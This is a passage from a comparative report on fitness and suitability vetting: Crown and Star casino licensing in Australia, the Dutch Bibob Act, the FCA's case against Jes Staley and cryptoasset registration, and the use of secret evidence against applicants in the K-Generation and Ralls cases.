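- A$20 million for underpaying tax

In July 2023 the Federal Court ordered Crown to pay a further A$450 million for breaching anti-money-laundering law in Melbourne and Perth. Crown had told the court that paying such a sum immediately could affect its solvency. A casino licensee must also be financially sound, so the penalty could have made Crown unsuitable on financial grounds as well. The VGCCC investigated and was satisfied that Crown was viable, largely because its parent companies had kept funding it.

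Crown remained uncooperative for a time after the royal commission found it unsuitable. Customers had been wedging plastic picks into gambling machines to make them play continuously. When the regulator ordered Crown to stop this, the company argued that the order covered only picks with its own logo. Its first response to a disciplinary case about problem gambling was so combative that a new chair later withdrew it and sent a contrite one. Scott remembered the withdrawal as part of a wider change in Crown's attitude, which suggests that replacing people mattered more than Bant's theory might imply.

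In March 2024 the VGCCC announced that it was clearly satisfied that Crown was suitable. *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024) relied heavily on reports by O'Bryan, who had found no evidence during his term of the serious, systemic misconduct that Finkelstein had uncovered. Crown had stopped dealing with junkets and closed the suspect bank account, and Australian residents could play its machines only with a registered card and a preset spending limit. The VGCCC conceded that some reforms were unfinished, and ordered Crown to complete them and report on its progress. Scott said the order covered the next three years.

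The commissioners had found no legal precedent for "clearly satisfied". Their written reasons required "actual persuasion" that Crown was suitable. But Scott told Planzer that they eventually had "no level of comfort" that the evidence showed Crown was still unsuitable. This is a weaker test than the one in the reasons, because Crown was supposed to lose its licence if the evidence left them undecided. Scott added that finding Crown suitable was the only decision all five felt comfortable with.

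New South Wales accepted Crown as suitable in Sydney the following month. In Western Australia, an independent monitor approved Crown's plan for becoming suitable and checked that the company carried it out. The Racing and Gaming Minister, an elected politician, made the final decision based partly on the monitor's last report, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Casino licensee found suitable by the Racing and Gaming Minister*.

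### The Star

Star Entertainment, Crown's main rival, has casinos in Sydney, Brisbane and on the Gold Coast. Adam Bell, a senior barrister, conducted an inquiry for the New South Wales regulator and found in 2022 that Star was unsuitable to run the Sydney casino. That October the state fined Star A$100 million, suspended its licence and appointed a manager to run the casino for 90 days, as Hearst reported in *Star Entertainment Group’s licence suspended, fined AUD$100M (€64M) for AML failures*. This was close to the arrangement Finkelstein had rejected in Melbourne. The manager was still there in 2024, when Bell held a second inquiry and found Star unsuitable again, but the state still did not cancel the licence.

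Phil Crawford, who commissioned the Bell reviews and later headed the state's casino commission, guessed that criminals had laundered billions of dollars through Star, although he said nobody knew the amount. In an interview carried by Head Topics' *Phil Crawford leaves NSW casino watchdog after decade of gambling regulation*, he said the problems had seemed obvious once his officials looked. Earlier official checks had missed them. According to Mondaq's *The Star Decision* (2026), a 2016 report commissioned by the state's gambling authority found that Star had adequate systems for managing the laundering risks of junkets, and a 2017 federal review was also positive. Star's non-executive directors had received the 2016 report, and in March 2026 the Federal Court found that they had not breached their duties.

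The court found against Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, and Paula Martin, the former general counsel. It fined Bekier A$700,000, banned him from managing companies for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000. Both have appealed, according to Mondaq's *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*.

Star's finances deteriorated while it tried to regain its licence. It came close to administration, the Australian form of insolvency protection, before the American casino company Bally's and the Mathieson family invested A$300 million in 2025. Bally's took control that November. The next month Star named Bruce Mathieson Jnr as chief executive, subject to regulators' approval, according to ReadWrite's *Star Entertainment CFO and COO exit after Bally's takeover* (2025). Star lost another A$307.3 million in the year to June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Australia's Star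 Entertainment warns tough conditions to persist after annual loss*.

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Court fined Star A$260 million for breaking anti-money-laundering law. AUSTRAC, the federal agency that brought the case, had asked for A$400 million, while Star argued that anything over A$100 million would force it into liquidation. Star has 19 months to pay in four instalments, but the Otago Daily Times article *Aussie casino given monster fine for money-laundering breaches* described it as on the brink of administration. The day before the judgment, Star's chair, Soo Kim of Bally's, told shareholders that "the fire is out" and the rebuilding was starting. The article does not mention any finding that Star has become suitable again, and new owners and a settled penalty would not amount to one.

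### How real was the threat of revocation?

Neither Crown nor Star has permanently lost a casino. Southbank Local News' *Royal Commission "didn't go hard" enough on Crown* quotes a critic who thought Crown had become "too big to fail and too big to regulate". This view has some support in Finkelstein's finding that many of Crown's executives had treated obeying the law as a question of the odds of getting caught and the likely penalty. Such executives would notice that Crown kept its licence after several kinds of serious misconduct, and that Star survived a second finding of unsuitability.

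Scott denied that Crown's size put pressure on the VGCCC. He said the commissioners excluded the economic consequences from their decision on suitability, and could do so because they had prepared for a refusal. Under what they called Plan B, the regulator confidentially retained a manager who could take over the casino, and negotiated binding agreements with Crown and the government to keep it open during a handover. Crown had to pay for this work. No such plan existed in 2021, when Finkelstein openly gave weight to the harm closure would cause. By 2024 Victoria could have cancelled the licence without closing the casino, which makes the threat of cancellation more believable, although nobody has tested whether the handover would have worked.

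The strongest evidence that supervision worked comes from Melbourne, where Crown changed its owner, board and controls, and a special manager with full access found no repeat of the old misconduct. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the deadline, the fines, the new laws and Blackstone's purchase all came within about two years, and most of the evidence dates from when Crown knew its licence depended on good behaviour. Star also had an outsider in charge and a licence at stake, but it failed its second inquiry.

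Of those who owned the casinos during the misconduct, Packer's company was able to sell its stake in Crown, much as the English judges had feared an owner might, while Star's shareholders did far worse. Star's shares once traded above A$3.80 and stood at 13 cents before the October 2026 judgment, according to International Business Times' *Bally's Australian Subsidiary Fined $183 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Violations*. Because the penalties came late, much of their cost fell on the new owners. Most of Crown's fines followed Blackstone's purchase, and Star must now pay A$260 million for breaches that ended three years before Bally's took control.

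## The Dutch Bibob Act: refusing permits over links to crime

The Netherlands screens applicants for links to crime in many fields besides gambling. Under the Bibob Act, in force since June 2003, a municipality, province or other public body can refuse a permit if there is a serious danger that the holder will use it for crime. It can refuse subsidies on the same ground and, with some differences, public contracts and property deals. "Bibob" is short for a Dutch title meaning "promoting integrity assessments by public administration".

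The Act is meant to keep public bodies from unwittingly helping criminals. In the 1990s there were signs that criminal organisations were using permits, subsidies and public contracts to launder money or commit other offences. Winter, Beukers and colleagues (2025) explain in an official evaluation, *Onderzoek aanpassingen en gebruik van de Wet Bibob sinds 2020*, that legislators were unhappy that the government might be helping criminals while spending heavily to catch them. The first version covered trades in which a parliamentary inquiry had found crime mixed with legitimate business, or a high risk of it, including bars, brothels, cannabis cafés, road haulage and construction. Parliament extended the Act to property deals in 2013 and to all public contracts in 2020, partly because it expected criminals to move into whatever the Act left out.

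### What Article 3 requires

Article 3 describes two main forms of serious danger. The applicant may use the permit to profit from the proceeds of crime, for example by laundering drug money through a restaurant, or may use it to commit offences. A public body can also refuse or revoke a permit if it has reason to suspect that someone committed an offence, such as lying on the application form, to get or keep it.

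The official first asks whether the facts indicate, or give reasonable grounds to suspect, that the applicant is connected with criminal offences. The official considers the strength of the suspicion and the nature of the connection, along with the amount of money involved if the concern is criminal proceeds, or the number of past offences if the concern is future ones. Those past offences must relate to the activity the permit is for. For example, past fines for breaking housing law can count against a landlord who wants permission to split up a building.

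Applicants answer for their own offences and for those of companies they run or used to run. Someone else's offences count if that person, now or in the past:

- directs the applicant, directly or indirectly
- controls the applicant
- supplies the applicant with capital
- is in a business partnership with the applicant

This list is more definite than the undefined "associations" in Nevada's casino law, but courts have often had to interpret its last item, "business partnership". For years they read it broadly enough to include landlords, mortgage lenders and even relatives. They now require a lasting, structural relationship. In 2021 the Council of State, which hears final appeals in most Bibob cases, considered a case about a sandwich shop in Kerkrade whose two representatives both had records. One of them had stepped down as manager, but the judges found that the two were still partners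 because they were setting up a gym together in Morocco.

In January 2025 the same court was stricter with the authorities. An authority had refused a licence to a catering business that rented its premises and fittings from a man linked to fraudulent bankruptcy. The Council of State held that a landlord was not a business partner unless he had some say in how the tenant ran the business, and the authority had not shown that he did. Winter and colleagues expect such influence to be hard to prove because it can be subtle.

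A refusal must be proportionate to the danger and to the seriousness of the offences, so even a serious danger does not automatically justify one. If the danger is smaller, the authority can grant the permit with conditions. Since 2020 it has also been able to do this when the danger is serious but the offences are not serious enough for refusal. The conditions must also be proportionate. The Council of State let one authority demand audited accounts from a grill restaurant, but rejected a ban on the presence of a former partner with a record of tax offences, who lived upstairs and was a close relative of the operator.

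### How much evidence is enough

The authority does not need a conviction to refuse a permit. Since 2020 the Act has treated final administrative fines and paid out-of-court settlements, like convictions, as facts that indicate a connection with crime. The authority may also consider a case that prosecutors dropped, because its test differs from theirs. It can decide for itself that an applicant committed forgery by leaving a past fine or conviction off the Bibob questionnaire, without reporting the matter to the police.

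Two brothel cases suggest how much evidence a city needs to act on its suspicions. In Alkmaar, the council suspected that the owner of 92 of the red-light district's 120 windows had bought them partly with the ransom paid for the beer magnate Freddy Heineken. A lower court thought the evidence was too weak, but the Council of State found sufficient reason to doubt the financing, and the owner had six weeks to close, according to DutchNews' *Alkmaar to close down most of its red light district* (2011). DutchNews' *Groningen refused leave to close brothels* (2008) reports that the Council of State stopped Groningen from closing five brothels over their owner's integrity that year because the city had not made a proper case.

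The Bibob Act requires the public body to justify its suspicion, so Dutch applicants are in a better position than the Perlman brothers, who had to prove their good character to New Jersey's casino regulators. The main exception is an applicant who refuses to complete the questionnaire or answer further questions, because the Act lets officials treat the refusal itself as a serious danger.

### One file from questionnaire to court

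Someone who wants to open a bar may have to complete a questionnaire about the business, its owners and its financing. Staatscourant's *Regeling Bibob-formulieren 2024* (2024) prescribes this form and another on which the municipality records the findings of its own inquiry. For its inquiry, the municipality can consult public sources, some tax data and the applicant's criminal record. Since 2020 it has also had access to the criminal records of certain other people, such as the applicant's managers and financiers. It can also check a national register of earlier danger findings and of applicants who withdrew in suspicious circumstances.

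If this does not settle the matter, the municipality can ask for advice from the national Bibob bureau, which is part of the justice ministry and has access to more confidential sources. The bureau can refuse the request if the municipality has done too little work itself. It has eight weeks to answer, or twelve with an extension, and the deadline for the permit decision moves back accordingly. Its advice must conclude that there is no danger, a lesser danger or a serious danger. Some municipalities find these categories too crude and complain that "no danger" comes across as approval of the applicant, although the bureau does not mean that the applicant is trustworthy.

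The municipality makes the decision and cannot simply copy the advice. Under general administrative law, it must make sure that the bureau investigated carefully, and it can request supplementary advice if something is unclear or the applicant produces new information. This check is needed. In 2024 a committee that reviews samples of the bureau's work found that the conclusion was a good fit in 86 per cent of 42 advices. In a survey by Winter and colleagues, 27 per cent of the public bodies that answered the question had departed from an advice at least once. Their most common reason was that they weighed the risk differently against other factors, but some thought the advice was poorly supported.

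An applicant facing refusal can first respond to the proposed decision. After the decision, they can object to the municipality, then appeal to an administrative court and finally to the Council of State. Applicants usually receive the documents that support the decision, including the bureau's advice, though not always all of its annexes. They are less likely than some foreign investors to face evidence they cannot see.

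Most public bodies said they upheld fewer than 5 per cent of objections, or none. The courts have become more demanding, particularly about proportionality. When a pig farmer in Laarbeek refused to fill in the questionnaire, the municipality revoked his environmental permit. In March 2022 the Council of State ruled that the municipality had not explained why a milder penalty, such as a temporary withdrawal, would not be enough. The municipality then withdrew the permit temporarily, but a judge blocked that as well. By then a criminal court had convicted the farmer and imposed a suspended closure of the business, which made the municipality's measure less urgent.

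People listed in the register of earlier findings have much less protection. They cannot object to or appeal against an entry, and officials do not have to tell them about it. An applicant who withdraws may therefore come under suspicion in another city without knowing why.

### The closure of Yab Yum

Amsterdam withdrew the licence of Yab Yum, a luxury brothel, in 2007 because it suspected that the owner, Hennie Vittali, was a front man for the Hells Angels motorcycle gang. In court, the city's lawyer alleged that the gang had taken over the club in 1999 after blackmail and threats, paying €1.8 million for a business with an estimated market price of €9 million. If so, someone other than the licence holder controlled the club, which is one of the links listed in Article 3. Yab Yum publicly denied any connection with the Hells Angels.

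An Amsterdam court sided with the city in January 2008 (DutchNews, *Amsterdam sex club must close*, 2008), and the brothel, Yab Yum, closed within days. In July 2009, eighteen months after the closure, the Council of State agreed that the city had been right to close it because of its underworld connections (DutchNews, *Council of state backs brothel closure*, 2009). The Caesars casino in Atlantic City, by contrast, stayed open until its appeals were over.

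The owner later applied for a new licence. According to NL Times' *Yab Yum may not again become sex club* (2013), the national bureau concluded that there was a serious risk of abuse, and Mayor Eberhard van der Laan refused. The Act kept a suspected criminal front out of the sex trade but did not take away the building. The mansion had reopened the month before as a museum, which did not require a licence, as DutchNews' *Former luxury brothel may not reopen, Amsterdam mayor rules* (2013) noted.

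The 2013 refusal only weakly confirms the original allegations, because the bureau applied the same test of danger and did not decide whether anyone was guilty. The city also had another reason to want the brothel closed, since the mayor at the time, Job Cohen, was trying to reduce the number of sex businesses in the centre. This does not mean that the suspicion was a pretext, but an official who already wants a business closed may be too easily convinced that the evidence is strong enough, so it matters that the courts examined the decision.

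### Refusals, delay and deterrence

Authorities seldom refuse a permit after a Bibob inquiry. In the survey by Winter and colleagues, 160 public bodies reported more than 27,000 Bibob inquiries into permits between 2020 and 2024. Authorities granted the permit in more than 80 per cent of inquiries into new applications and refused it in about 5 per cent. When they examined existing permits, they revoked fewer than 5 per cent and left more than 90 per cent unchanged. The authorities reported these figures themselves, and a few large cities account for much of the total. The inquiries also mostly concern trades that officials already considered risky, so the refusal rate among all applicants would probably be lower.

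The bureau's results look much harsher. Between 2020 and 2024 it found a serious danger in 45 per cent of its advices on average, a lesser danger in 13 per cent and no danger in 31 per cent. Authorities tend to send it the cases they cannot resolve themselves, which probably explains most of the difference. They are also sending it fewer cases, and the number of advices it issued fell from 422 in 2021 to 223 in 2024. Many of the officials surveyed thought this was because they now had more powers of their own and more help from regional crime-information centres.

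Delay is a common complaint. The bureau delivered its advice within twelve weeks in 78 per cent of cases, but 42 per cent of the public bodies were dissatisfied with its speed. Some told the evaluators that it was business owners who suffered from the delays. Court proceedings can add much more time.

The number of refusals does not include people whom the Act deterred from applying. Officials believe it deters criminals, but those who used it for public contracts admitted they could not be sure. One municipality noticed that some care providers stopped bidding for its contracts after it began Bibob checks. It suspected that dishonest providers had moved to care paid for from patients' personal budgets, which the Act does not cover. If so, the checks protected the municipality but left those providers in the care sector. The long procedure may also discourage honest applicants, and nobody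 has measured how many honest or criminal applicants stay away.

Roozendaal (2022) wrote in *De laatste vijf jaar Wet Bibob* that the Act had proved useful despite early criticism. The evidence for this is mostly the experience of the officials who use the Act. Winter and colleagues also concluded that recent amendments had made the Act more effective, but found that many authorities still lacked the staff and knowledge to apply it properly.

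### Permits for data centres

The Act covers building and environmental permits and makes no exception for data centres. A municipality could therefore examine a company that applied for a permit to build one, or that bought or leased the land from the municipality. Building permits accounted for about 26 per cent of the bureau's advices on permits between 2020 and 2024, and environmental permits for about 9 per cent. Winter and colleagues do not break these figures down by type of building, so the figures do not show whether any applicant wanted to build a data centre.

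A case from February 2025 suggests how the Act might treat an investor in such a project. A company was refused building permits because of its ties to someone with a record of environmental offences. That person no longer controlled the company but was still entitled to a share of its profits. The Council of State held that the business partnership had not fully ended, so the offences could still count against the company. It nevertheless found the refusal wrong because the offences were not serious enough to show a serious danger. Winter and colleagues object that the court should have considered the seriousness of the offences later, when it assessed proportionality.

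Large companies have a particular problem with environmental permits. Some authorities say that the bureau counts breaches at all of a company's sites and finds a serious danger after three in a short period, however many sites the company has. A data-centre operator with sites in several countries could reach that number without having any link to organised crime. The power to attach conditions is useful here because it lets the authority avoid refusing a permit over minor breaches.

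The Act would be less useful against a hostile state. Its tests depend on criminal offences, so a foreign government's stake in a data centre would not by itself be a ground for refusal. Customers who rent the chips would probably not count as business partners unless they had some say in running the site. Dutch authorities often fail to obtain information about people and companies abroad. A small municipality could have to examine a multinational's owners, and fewer than half of municipalities with under 50,000 inhabitants asked for the bureau's advice between 2020 and 2024.

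## The fit and proper test in British finance and the Staley case

Specialist national regulators do the vetting in British finance, whereas a small Dutch municipality may have to do it alone. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) screens firms, the investors who buy into them and the people who run them. For banks, it shares the work with the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England responsible for their financial safety. Financial regulators may soon judge AI companies too, since New York has chosen its financial regulator to oversee frontier developers.

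### Firms, buyers and managers

A firm needs permission under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 before it can take deposits, sell insurance or manage investments. To get and keep permission, it must meet minimum standards called threshold conditions. One of them is suitability, which covers the firm's connections with other people, the skills and probity of its managers, and how it responds to the regulator's requests for information. Another concerns "close links", such as a parent company or anyone with 20 per cent or more of the votes or capital. These links must not prevent the regulator from supervising the firm effectively. The regulator can therefore refuse an application because the laws of the parent company's country would obstruct supervision, even if nobody suspects the parent of a crime, and the Dutch Bibob Act has no equivalent ground for refusal.

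Investors who want 10 per cent or more of a bank must get approval first, and again before their stake reaches 20, 30 or 50 per cent. Buying without approval is a crime. The regulator has 60 working days to decide, not counting any pause while it waits for more information. It considers the buyer's reputation and finances, the experience of anyone the buyer will put in charge, and whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. It can object only if it has reasonable grounds based on these criteria, or if the buyer's information is incomplete. If it misses the deadline, the purchase counts as approved. The rules are stricter for a new firm, which must satisfy the regulator and is not approved by default if the regulator fails to decide in time.

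For individuals, the FCA's handbook gives most weight to three considerations: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Integrity has no strict definition. The Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) repeats guidance from earlier cases that a person can lack integrity without being dishonest, for example by ignoring obviously suspicious signs or by recklessly telling others something they will rely on.

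The Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires each senior manager to have the regulator's approval and a written statement of the parts of the business they are responsible for, so that the regulator knows whom to question after a failure. The bank itself does much of the vetting. Under the rules in force when the FCA investigated Staley, a bank had to satisfy itself that a candidate was fit and proper before applying for approval, and then consider at least once a year whether the regulator would have grounds to withdraw it. For less senior staff who could still do serious harm, the bank issued its own certificates of fitness, which lasted no more than a year.

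Firms know their own staff better than a regulator can, which is a good reason to have them assess who is fit and proper. Firms find it harder to judge a chief executive, who may be the only person with the relevant facts and has a great deal to lose by sharing them.

### The letter from Barclays

Jes Staley met Jeffrey Epstein in 1999 or 2000, when Staley was running JPMorgan's private bank and Epstein was a client. Staley left JPMorgan in January 2013 and became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015, by which time Epstein had served a prison sentence. In July 2019 the American authorities arrested Epstein on charges of trafficking minors for sex, and newspapers wrote about his Wall Street connections, including Staley.

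The FCA began by telephoning Barclays' chairman, Nigel Higgins. Andrew Bailey, who then headed the FCA, later explained that Barclays had the first responsibility for considering what the reports meant for its chief executive's position. The call, on 15 August, lasted less than seven minutes. Higgins thought the FCA mainly wanted to know whether Staley could have been aware of the crimes. Jonathan Davidson, the FCA official who made the request, said he had also asked what the bank had done to understand the relationship.

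The FCA did not follow up with a written question, and its note of the call did not mention whether the relationship was close. Davidson argued that the bank's written reply would provide the record. The Upper Tribunal found this "extraordinary" and criticised the FCA for leaving doubt about what it wanted in such a serious matter.

Barclays' general counsel, Bob Hoyt, drafted the reply from what Staley had told him. An early draft described occasional meetings between Staley and Epstein. After Higgins spoke to Davidson again on 4 October, the draft instead stated that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before" Staley joined Barclays in 2015. Hoyt asked Staley to check that the wording was fair and accurate, and they discussed it by telephone for about five minutes. Hoyt said the new wording seemed right to him, given what Staley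 had described, but that Staley had to decide for himself. Staley approved the letter, asking only for a minor change to a different sentence. Barclays sent it on 8 October, and the FCA saw no need to ask more.

The following month JPMorgan told the FCA that investigations in the United States had turned up documents about the relationship. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain more than 1,200 emails and opened an investigation in December 2019. It later received more material from Epstein's estate through the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

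The correspondence showed that Staley's friendship with Epstein had continued long after he stopped running the private bank. In January 2015 Staley compared the two of them to Greek soldiers who stood shoulder to shoulder and would not flee. That April, after lunch on Epstein's private island, he told Epstein "I count u as a deep friend". During the summer and autumn he confided in Epstein about his recruitment by Barclays, including when the board would vote on it. They were still in contact that October, shortly before Barclays announced his appointment.

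In May 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1,812,800 and ban him from senior posts. He referred the decision to the Upper Tribunal. The findings were provisional until the tribunal ruled, as the FCA acknowledged when it published them.

### The friendship and the misleading account of it

The FCA accused Staley of recklessly approving two misleading statements to it, in breach of rules that required him to act with integrity, to be open and cooperative, and to disclose what the regulator would reasonably expect to know. Its case did not rest on his friendship with Epstein itself. The FCA did not allege that Staley had taken part in Epstein's crimes or known about them, and the Tribunal declined to make findings on either point.

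The friendship was evidence that the statements were false, and it was also why they were important. The Tribunal found that if the FCA had known the truth, it would have looked further into whether Staley was fit and proper. Nobody has ruled on how that inquiry would have ended. The Perlman brothers lost their place in New Jersey's casino industry because of their associations, whereas Staley lost his career in British banking because he misled the regulator about his. His case is therefore weak authority for banning people because of their associations, although it shows that a regulator can require an honest account of them.

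Staley argued that he and Epstein had been close only professionally. Higgins partly supported him, testifying that he wrote "extraordinarily affectionate emails to lots of people". The Tribunal read some of his messages to other business contacts and found none as warm as those to Epstein. It also pointed out that the letter had denied a close relationship of any kind. Under cross-examination, Staley accepted that he "misspoke" when he said the relationship was not close. He also claimed that "contact" in the letter meant meeting in person, and that Hoyt had told him so, but the Tribunal found no evidence of such advice.

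Staley's better argument depended on what the FCA had asked. If it had asked only whether he knew about the crimes, the letter could have seemed to him a fair answer, especially as he had not drafted it and Barclays' general counsel was comfortable with the wording. The FCA's poor records made this argument harder to dismiss. But both Higgins and Hoyt had understood that they needed the full story of the relationship to answer even the narrow question. The Tribunal concluded that Staley must have understood this too, and that a false statement would be inaccurate even in answer to a narrow question. This seems right, since someone trying to judge what Staley could have known about Epstein would want to know how close the two men were.

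To prove recklessness, the FCA had to establish three things:

- Staley knew facts that made the statements inaccurate
- he was aware of a risk that they would mislead the FCA
- it was unreasonable to take that risk

Staley conceded that the third would follow if the FCA proved the second. He denied being aware of any risk, so the Tribunal had to infer his state of mind. It found that he knew both statements were inaccurate and that the danger of misleading the regulator was obvious to him. He also had a motive, because a full account would probably have led to an investigation and put his job at risk. These findings come close to dishonesty, but the FCA had alleged recklessness, which the Tribunal treated as showing a lack of integrity without dishonesty.

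The FCA had to prove that its account was more likely than not. When someone seeks approval for a senior post, the burden of proof is on them, as it is on a casino applicant. This makes it easier for the regulator to keep a person out than to remove them later.

### What the Tribunal could decide afresh

The Tribunal heard all the evidence again, including material the FCA had obtained after making its decision. It could reach its own view of the facts on both the fine and the ban, but it had less power over the ban.

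A fine is a "disciplinary" matter, so the Tribunal can decide for itself what the FCA should do. In Staley's case it cut the fine to £1,107,306.92. The FCA had based its figure partly on deferred shares he was likely to receive, but Barclays had since cancelled them. The FCA objected that a lower fine would reward people for contesting cases after losing their bonuses. The Tribunal replied that the FCA's policy already allowed it to raise a penalty that was too small to deter anyone. It kept a 10 per cent increase for Staley's disciplinary record. The two regulators had fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

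A ban is "non-disciplinary" because its main purpose is to protect the public. In such cases the Tribunal can only dismiss the challenge or send the case back to the FCA, which must reconsider it in line with the Tribunal's findings. The Tribunal dismisses the challenge if the ban is within the range of reasonable decisions, even if its members might have chosen something milder. It may also dismiss the challenge if the FCA relied on some bad points but would inevitably reach the same decision without them. A gambling company whose application is refused has a stronger remedy, a full merits review.

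The Tribunal held that Staley's ban was reasonably open to the FCA. It gave weight to the importance of his post, his lack of remorse and his having been through the enforcement process only a year before the letter, and it thought his conduct could have damaged confidence in the financial system. It also accepted that there was no evidence he had acted without integrity at any other time in his career, and that he appeared to have run Barclays very well.

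A person can effectively win even when the Upper Tribunal sends their case back to the FCA. In the case that led to the Court of Appeal's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Thomas Seiler and Louise Whitestone* (2024), the Tribunal found that the FCA had not proved recklessness and returned the bans for reconsideration, and the FCA then dropped the proceedings. The outcome is less certain when the Tribunal leaves more for the FCA to decide. In a case involving a Mr Markou, the Tribunal ruled out any fine or disciplinary sanction but told the FCA to consider what other action might be appropriate, according to a Court of Appeal judgment published by The National Archives. The FCA appealed, partly over the extent of the Tribunal's jurisdiction.

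Staley did not seek permission to appeal by the deadline of 10 July 2025, and the ban took effect on 23 July with the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025). The ban covers senior management and other roles with significant influence at regulated firms, so he can still take a junior job in finance. It came nearly six years after the letter. Staley ran Barclays for almost two of those years while the FCA investigated him, until he left in 2021.

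### Did Barclays check enough?

In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and two members of the House of Representatives demanded answers from Barclays about Staley. LBC's *US senator calls for urgent probe into former Barclays boss ties* quotes their complaint that the board "simply took him at his word". They asked whether the bank had reviewed its hiring process and reminded it that its American licences depended on the character and fitness of its managers. Barclays replied that Staley had misled it and that it had investigated using the information available at the time.

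The Tribunal's findings partly support the bank. LBC says Higgins reportedly never asked Staley about his last contact with Epstein, but the Tribunal found that Higgins had asked when contact stopped and that Staley did not tell him about any contact after April 2015. Barclays had also searched its records for a client relationship with Epstein and found none. That search could not have revealed the friendship, because most of the correspondence dated from Staley's time at another bank.

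The lawmakers still have a point. The press had raised Staley's connection to Epstein in October 2015, before he started work, and Staley had told Epstein he would "play it simple" by presenting him as a former client. Four years later, Barclays still relied on Staley's own account to answer the FCA's question about him. Unlike the FCA, the bank could not compel JPMorgan to produce emails, but it could have told the FCA plainly that it had not checked his account against any documents.

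Anand and Schroeder report in *L'ancien patron de Barclays nie toute amitié avec Epstein* that after the ban, Staley again denied having been friends with Epstein, this time in a closed-door session with a committee of the House of Representatives. He was not under oath, and Democrats on the committee said they did not believe him. He and Barclays have also asked a court in Los Angeles to dismiss a lawsuit accusing them of misleading shareholders about the relationship.

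### Registering cryptoasset firms

The FCA's screening of cryptoasset firms had a much wider effect than the removal of one executive. Since January 2020, businesses that exchange assets such as bitcoin, or look after them for customers, have had to register with the FCA under Britain's anti-money-laundering regulations. Registration includes a suitability test. The FCA must refuse a firm unless the firm, its managers and its beneficial owners are fit and proper, and a conviction for any listed offence rules a person out. The test also covers skills, probity and the risk that criminals will use the business to launder money.

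By January 2023 the FCA had dealt with 265 applications and approved 41 (15 per cent). Another 195 (74 per cent) were refused or withdrawn, and the FCA rejected 29 (11 per cent) because essential parts were missing or too poor to assess. By comparison, Dutch authorities refuse about 5 per cent of new permit applications after a Bibob inquiry.

The FCA's feedback to applicants focused on weak assessments of money-laundering risk, inadequate controls and compliance officers without enough experience. An honest firm could have all these faults, so the British figures do not mean that 85 per cent of the industry was criminal. Withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because a firm may withdraw to avoid a public refusal or because it is tired of waiting.

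Crypto companies complained that the FCA was slow and that the delays were driving business abroad. Many of them had been trading before the rules took effect, so the FCA had to give them temporary registration while it assessed their applications, and it extended the deadline more than once. This let firms that later failed the test keep serving customers until the FCA reached a decision. The FCA has since become quicker and has approved a larger share of applicants. In October 2027 Britain is due to replace this registration with full authorisation, which will bring crypto firms under the threshold conditions and the Senior Managers regime.

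## Secret evidence in decisions about applicants

Jes Staley could read the emails that the FCA used against him and try to explain them, but other people who face a suitability test do not always get that chance. Evidence of links to organised crime often comes from informants, and evidence of links to a foreign state often comes from intelligence agencies. An official who shows it to the applicant may expose an informant or reveal how an agency collects information. If the official withholds it, the applicant has to answer an allegation without knowing what supports it. This is especially hard under rules like New Jersey's, where the applicant must remove the regulator's doubts.

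### The police files on a karaoke club

In October 2005 Genargi Krasnov's company, K-Generation, applied for a licence to open a karaoke club in Adelaide. South Australian law required him to be fit and proper, a test that included the reputation, honesty and integrity of his associates. The state's police commissioner intervened to argue that Krasnov and his partner, Adeline Tay, were not fit and proper.

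At a hearing in December 2006 a police sergeant handed over two files of "criminal intelligence". A law passed the previous year let the police keep such material from applicants. The term covered information about actual or suspected crime if disclosing it could reasonably be expected to harm an investigation or reveal a confidential source. The state's attorney-general had told parliament that motorcycle gangs were moving into the liquor trade, that organised crime typically worked through people without convictions, and that the police were reluctant to disclose what they knew because doing so could endanger informants.

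Krasnov gave evidence and produced declarations of his good character. The sergeant also presented open material about one of Krasnov's associates, so Krasnov may have guessed part of the case against him, but he never saw the files. In January 2007 the licensing commissioner refused the application because granting it would be "contrary to the public interest", and gave no further explanation. On review, a judge of the state's Licensing Court adjourned for 20 minutes to read the files, then said he would reach the same view.

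Krasnov argued that a court which had to hear secret police evidence was no longer independent, as the Australian constitution required. All seven judges rejected this in the High Court of Australia's *K-Generation Pty Limited v Liquor Licensing Court* (2009). Chief Justice French accepted that the law infringed both open justice and procedural fairness. He thought it was nevertheless valid because it left the courts enough control over the evidence. In his view, a judge could:

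- decide that the information did not meet the definition of criminal intelligence
- give it little or no weight, for example because nobody had cross-examined the source or because it was mere "suspicion or innuendo"
- show it to the applicant's lawyers if they promised not to tell their client
- give the applicant a summary of the conclusions without the details or sources

The attorney-general had described a much harsher law to parliament, one that required the court to exclude applicants and their lawyers. French held that this description could not replace the words of the statute. The state's lawyers supported the milder reading, while Krasnov's lawyers argued for the harsher one, which would have made the law easier to strike down.

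Krasnov lost his appeal and had to pay costs. He had benefited little from the safeguards French described. His lawyer had not asked the licensing commissioner for a summary, and had agreed that the Licensing Court should look at the police files before deciding whether to hear anything else. Later applicants can ask for more, but whether they get it depends on the judge.

### Wind farms near a Navy bombing zone

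Ralls Corporation is an American company whose two Chinese owners held senior posts in the Sany group, a manufacturer whose products include wind turbines. In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies that had the land rights, contracts and permits to build wind farms in Oregon. One site was inside the US Navy's restricted airspace and bombing zone, and the others were within seven miles of it.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can review purchases that could give foreigners control of an American business. Ralls notified CFIUS in June, after hearing that the Defense Department would otherwise start a review. Ralls submitted 25 pages, answered questions and gave a presentation. In July CFIUS ordered it to stop construction and keep away from the sites. In September President Barack Obama ordered it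 to give up the companies within 90 days, under a statute that requires "credible evidence" of a threat to national security. The statute bars courts from reviewing the President's findings.

Neither CFIUS nor the President told Ralls what the threat was or showed it any of the evidence, even the unclassified part. The location of the sites could not fully explain the decision, because the government conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

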